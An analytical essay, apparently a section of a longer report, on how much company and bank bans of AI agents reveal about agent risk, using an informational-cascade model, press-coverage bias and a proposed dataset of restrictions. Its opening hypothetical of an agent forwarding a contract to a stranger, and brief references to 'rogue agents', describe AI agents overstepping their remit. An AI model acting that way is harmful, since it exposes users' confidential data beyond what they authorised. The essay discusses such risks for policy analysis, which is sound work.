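An outside observer learns more from a ban when the company bases it on its own knowledge. A company that finds in its logs that an agent forwarded a contract to a stranger knows something outsiders don't. If a company's managers have only read the same news story as everyone else, an observer learns little more from the ban than their opinion of the story.

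A ban is useful evidence about future rules for agents only if it targets autonomy rather than one product. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code doesn't meet this condition because the company told its engineers to use another coding tool instead.

Finally, an observer can learn more from a ban if the company gives up something useful by imposing it. A law firm gives up nothing by forbidding an agent that none of its lawyers want, so a slight worry is reason enough. If the agent saved each lawyer five hours a week, the firm would need a much stronger reason to forbid it.

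A ban that passes all four tests can still be a mistake, and several such bans are weaker evidence than they appear if the companies copied one another.

### Why ten bans can be worth two

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private, imperfect judgement of its value and can see what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to copy earlier choices regardless of their own judgement.

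Suppose companies decide in turn whether to ban an agent. The risk is either high, which would justify a ban, or low, and the two are equally likely before anyone acts. Each company makes its own assessment, which is right 70% of the time, and follows it if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first company bans the agent only if it judges the risk to be high. It has a 70% chance of making that judgment if the risk really is high and a 30% chance if the risk is low. Its ban therefore multiplies an outside observer's odds that the risk is high by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

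The second company can work this out. If it also judges the risk high, it bans the agent. If it judges the risk low, the two assessments cancel out, so it follows its own and allows the agent. A second ban therefore also reveals a private judgement, and the odds rise to about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%.

If the third company judges the risk to be low, the odds fall from 5.4 to 2.3, which still favours high risk, so it bans the agent anyway. It would also have banned the agent if it had judged the risk to be high, so an outsider learns nothing from its ban. Every later company is in the same position.

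| Bans in a row | Odds of high risk if later companies copy | Odds of high risk if every company judges independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 5.4 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.4 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 1 | About 4,800 to 1 |

An observer who mistook ten copied bans for ten independent ones would be almost certain that the risk was high, when the evidence supported a probability of only 84%. In this example, companies eventually settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, even though each reasons correctly from what it knows.

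Bikhchandani and colleagues' original model breaks ties with a coin toss. The second ban is therefore weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin toss. Two bans multiply the odds by only about 3, and companies settle on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often heads of security are right about agents. Real companies also don't decide one at a time in a fixed order. They can read security research as well as watch competitors, and they keep many bans private, so others cannot copy them. But companies that don't copy one another may still rely on the same evidence. If Kakao, Naver and Karrot all relied on one security report, they would also have shared its errors. The value of their three restrictions as evidence probably lies between the two columns.

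A respected adviser can start a cascade even sooner. In the model, if the person with the most accurate judgement goes first, everyone else follows immediately, so the whole group's behaviour reflects one person's judgement. Gartner's advice to block AI browsers could have had this effect on security departments that trusted Gartner's judgement over their own.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so few judgements. In the example above, if a public test as reliable as one company's assessment found the agent safe, the next company would go back to relying on its own judgement, even if a hundred others had already banned the agent. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where 60% of 84 growers had adopted a new hybrid corn by 1947. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse, and two years later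 only 3% were still growing it. A sudden wave of companies lifting their bans would therefore not show that agents had become much safer, since a small piece of good news could have caused it.

The main problem in the model is that companies see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, contrasts this with the case where everyone can also see what earlier people knew. Information then keeps accumulating, and people eventually settle on the right choice. A company that published the results of its tests would help others much more than one that announced only a ban.

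### Distortions in the public record

Outsiders mostly learn about bans from the press, which has little reason to report routine approvals. Suppose 100 companies ban an agent and 900 allow it. If journalists report 20% of the bans and 1% of the approvals, the public hears about 20 bans and nine approvals. Someone who counted the stories would conclude that about 70% of companies had banned the agent, when the true share was 10%.

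Articles that cover both the danger of agents and companies' moves to allow them may still emphasise the danger. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the Axios report on agents inside American bank accounts, has a headline about "unvetted" agents. Further down, it reports that most banks had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it. Several executives recognised that customers would want to use agents and that banks needed to find a middle ground.

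Anonymous sources make such reports hard to weigh. Unnamed bank executives told Mills the situation was horrifying, while a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Both accounts may be right, since the executives could work at other banks. But outsiders cannot check what the executives saw, and the executives might have wanted to build support for restrictions.

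Repeated coverage can also make one set of anonymous sources look like several. The day after the Axios report, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* told the same story and quoted Mills. It credited Axios, but anyone counting headlines would have recorded two reports of the problem.

Headlines can overstate the facts, as when WIRED first used "ban" for a case that included one manager's order to his team at Meta. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) has a headline telling customers "they're on their own" if an agent makes a mistake or hackers get into it. The banks claim roughly this in their new terms, but federal law may still protect a customer after a hack.

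Commercial motives weaken a ban as evidence of danger, even if the danger is real. Suppose half of all banks would block outside agents to protect their deposits, whatever the risk, while the other half follow an assessment that is right 70% of the time. A bank then has an 85% chance of blocking agents if the risk is high and a 65% chance if it is low. One bank's ban multiplies the odds of high risk by only 1.3, compared with 2.3 if every bank followed its assessment.

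A bank might refuse outside AI agents to stop customers from moving their savings elsewhere, and the deposits at stake are large enough to make this a serious possibility. A senior partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher said banks would have to give customers reasons to keep their savings with them, such as loyalty programmes linked to loan rates (Albu). If a bank kept its deposits this way and still refused outside agents, its refusal would be better evidence that the agents are dangerous.

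Legal caution has a similar effect. A bank that does not know who must pay for an agent's mistakes may refuse even an agent that rarely makes any. According to Albu, officials also believe the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. A ban caused by this uncertainty is poor evidence of how often agents fail, but it may be a decent predictor of a new liability rule, because banks and officials see the same gap in the law.

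Private contact between companies and officials also makes it harder to tell who acted first. Albu cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in customers using agents for financial transactions. In such a conversation, a bank can learn what its regulator would welcome, then announce a restriction that seems to come before any official action.

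### Three restrictions compared

The four tests give very different results for Massive's warning about OpenClaw, the British banks' bans on customers' agents, and the American banks' limits on their own agents.

| Test | Massive's warning | British banks' bans | American banks' limits on their own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came before official action | Yes, for OpenClaw | Partly: after a review began, but before any specific rule | Unclear: regulators were already asking questions |
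| Rests on the company's own knowledge | Very little | Not shown | Partly |
| Targets autonomy | No | Partly | Yes |
| Costs the company something | Almost nothing | Unclear; may save money | Yes |

Massive does best on timing because it warned its staff ten days before China's industry ministry issued its first warning about OpenClaw. But none of its employees had installed the program, so the company had no experience of it going wrong and gave up nothing by discouraging it. Massive also objected to unvetted software in general rather than to autonomy.

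Massive's ban was a sensible precaution, but it is little evidence of how dangerous agents are. The company's later decision to build ClawPod is arguably better evidence of its views, because it had to spend money on the product. That decision suggests that Massive expected many people to use agents, though not necessarily that it thought them safe.

The British bans are harder to assess. The Financial Conduct Authority had been reviewing the use of AI in retail finance since January 2026, so the banks knew that their regulator was interested. They could have learned from their own login records how agents behaved, but the press described the bans as precautionary, and none of the banks is known to have published such evidence. The bans are broader than a ban on OpenClaw because they cover many products, but they depend on whether an agent comes from outside the bank, not on how much it does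 without a person's approval.

It is also unclear whether the bans cost the banks anything. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites figures from Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, showing that organisations that block legitimate bots lose an average of $3 million in revenue a year, and that 62% put the cost at $1 million or more. A large bank might lose considerably more. But a bank could easily save more than it loses if blocking agents keeps cheap deposits in place.

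A company may also ban all agents for the innocent reason that it cannot tell good agent traffic from bad. Darwinium reports that about 52% of banks could not make this distinction, compared with about 40% of organisations across industries. A bank in that position has to block both kinds or let both in. Darwinium has an interest in the problem, since companies that cannot tell the difference are potential customers.

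The press reports name five British banks. In the example above, five independent judgements would multiply the odds by 69. If three of the banks had followed the first two, the figure would be 5.4. If some were mainly protecting their deposits, it would be lower still.

The American banks' limits on their own agents are the best evidence of the three. They restrict how long an agent can work and what it can access, whichever company supplied the model. They also burden the banks, which must prepare backup plans and give up some of the work their agents could do. Since these limits do not keep out a competitor's agent, the fear of losing deposits cannot explain them.

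The banks were reacting to an incident at OpenAI rather than to information of their own. Reuters reported that several of them then set up internal teams to examine their systems. Those teams could have found weaknesses that outsiders don't know about, but their findings are not public. It is also not known when each bank acted, and regulators were already asking banks about their AI systems by mid-October.

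The most informative of the three restrictions is therefore also the hardest to verify. Because it is not a ban, an observer who collected only bans would miss it.

### A better record of restrictions

A public dataset could make these comparisons much easier if it recorded six facts about each restriction. The entry for Samsung's ban on chatbots might be nearly complete, but the entry for the order to one team at Meta would be missing much of this information, as is usual.

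| Field | What it helps to establish | Samsung's chatbot ban | The order at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Whether the company acted before officials or competitors | May 2023 | Shortly before mid-February 2026 |
| Scope | Who and what the rule covers | Company devices and internal networks | One team's regular work laptops |
| Stated reason | Whether the company objects to autonomy, a supplier or the cost | Leaks of sensitive information | Fear of a privacy breach |
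| Triggering incident | Whether the company had knowledge of its own | Employees uploaded source code | None reported |
| Exceptions | How much the company gave up | Personal devices, without company data | Not known |
| Date lifted | How long the concern lasted, and what resolved it | In stages, with wide access from June 2026 | Not known |

The date a ban was lifted may be the most neglected of these. The result of Valere's trial of OpenClaw, for example, never became public. If most companies lifted their bans after testing an agent, that would be evidence that the early fears were too strong or the safeguards worked. Bans kept after testing would deserve more weight than they did on the first day.

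With enough entries, researchers could replace the invented 70% with an estimate. They could check how often a ban came before a serious incident or an official rule, and how often nothing followed. They could also see whether bans on autonomy predicted rules better than bans on single products. The dates would help them look for copying, especially if companies said whether they knew about earlier bans.

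A dataset drawn from news stories would still overrepresent bans. A better method would be to ask the same questions every three months of a few hundred companies from many industries, including companies that allow agents. Some would refuse, since a list of blocked programs can help an attacker. They might agree if the researchers published only totals and kept company names private.

Existing incident databases track AI incidents rather than the terms of company bans. The OECD's monitor collects news articles and sorts them mainly by harm. Its entry on the Korean restrictions has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the AI system's task. It has no fields for the devices a ban covers, the exceptions the company allows or the date the company lifts the ban.

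The monitor's main categories are also a poor guide to bans. The Korean restrictions count as a hazard, but the OECD's entry that mentions Meta counts as an incident because its source article described stolen credentials and malware. Someone who searched only for incidents would miss the restrictions at Kakao, Naver and Karrot.

The machine-written summaries can also overstate what happened, as they did with the supposed ban at Meta and the data exposure in Korea. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. The monitor is still convenient for finding articles about bans, but a person would have to read each article to record the ban's scope correctly.
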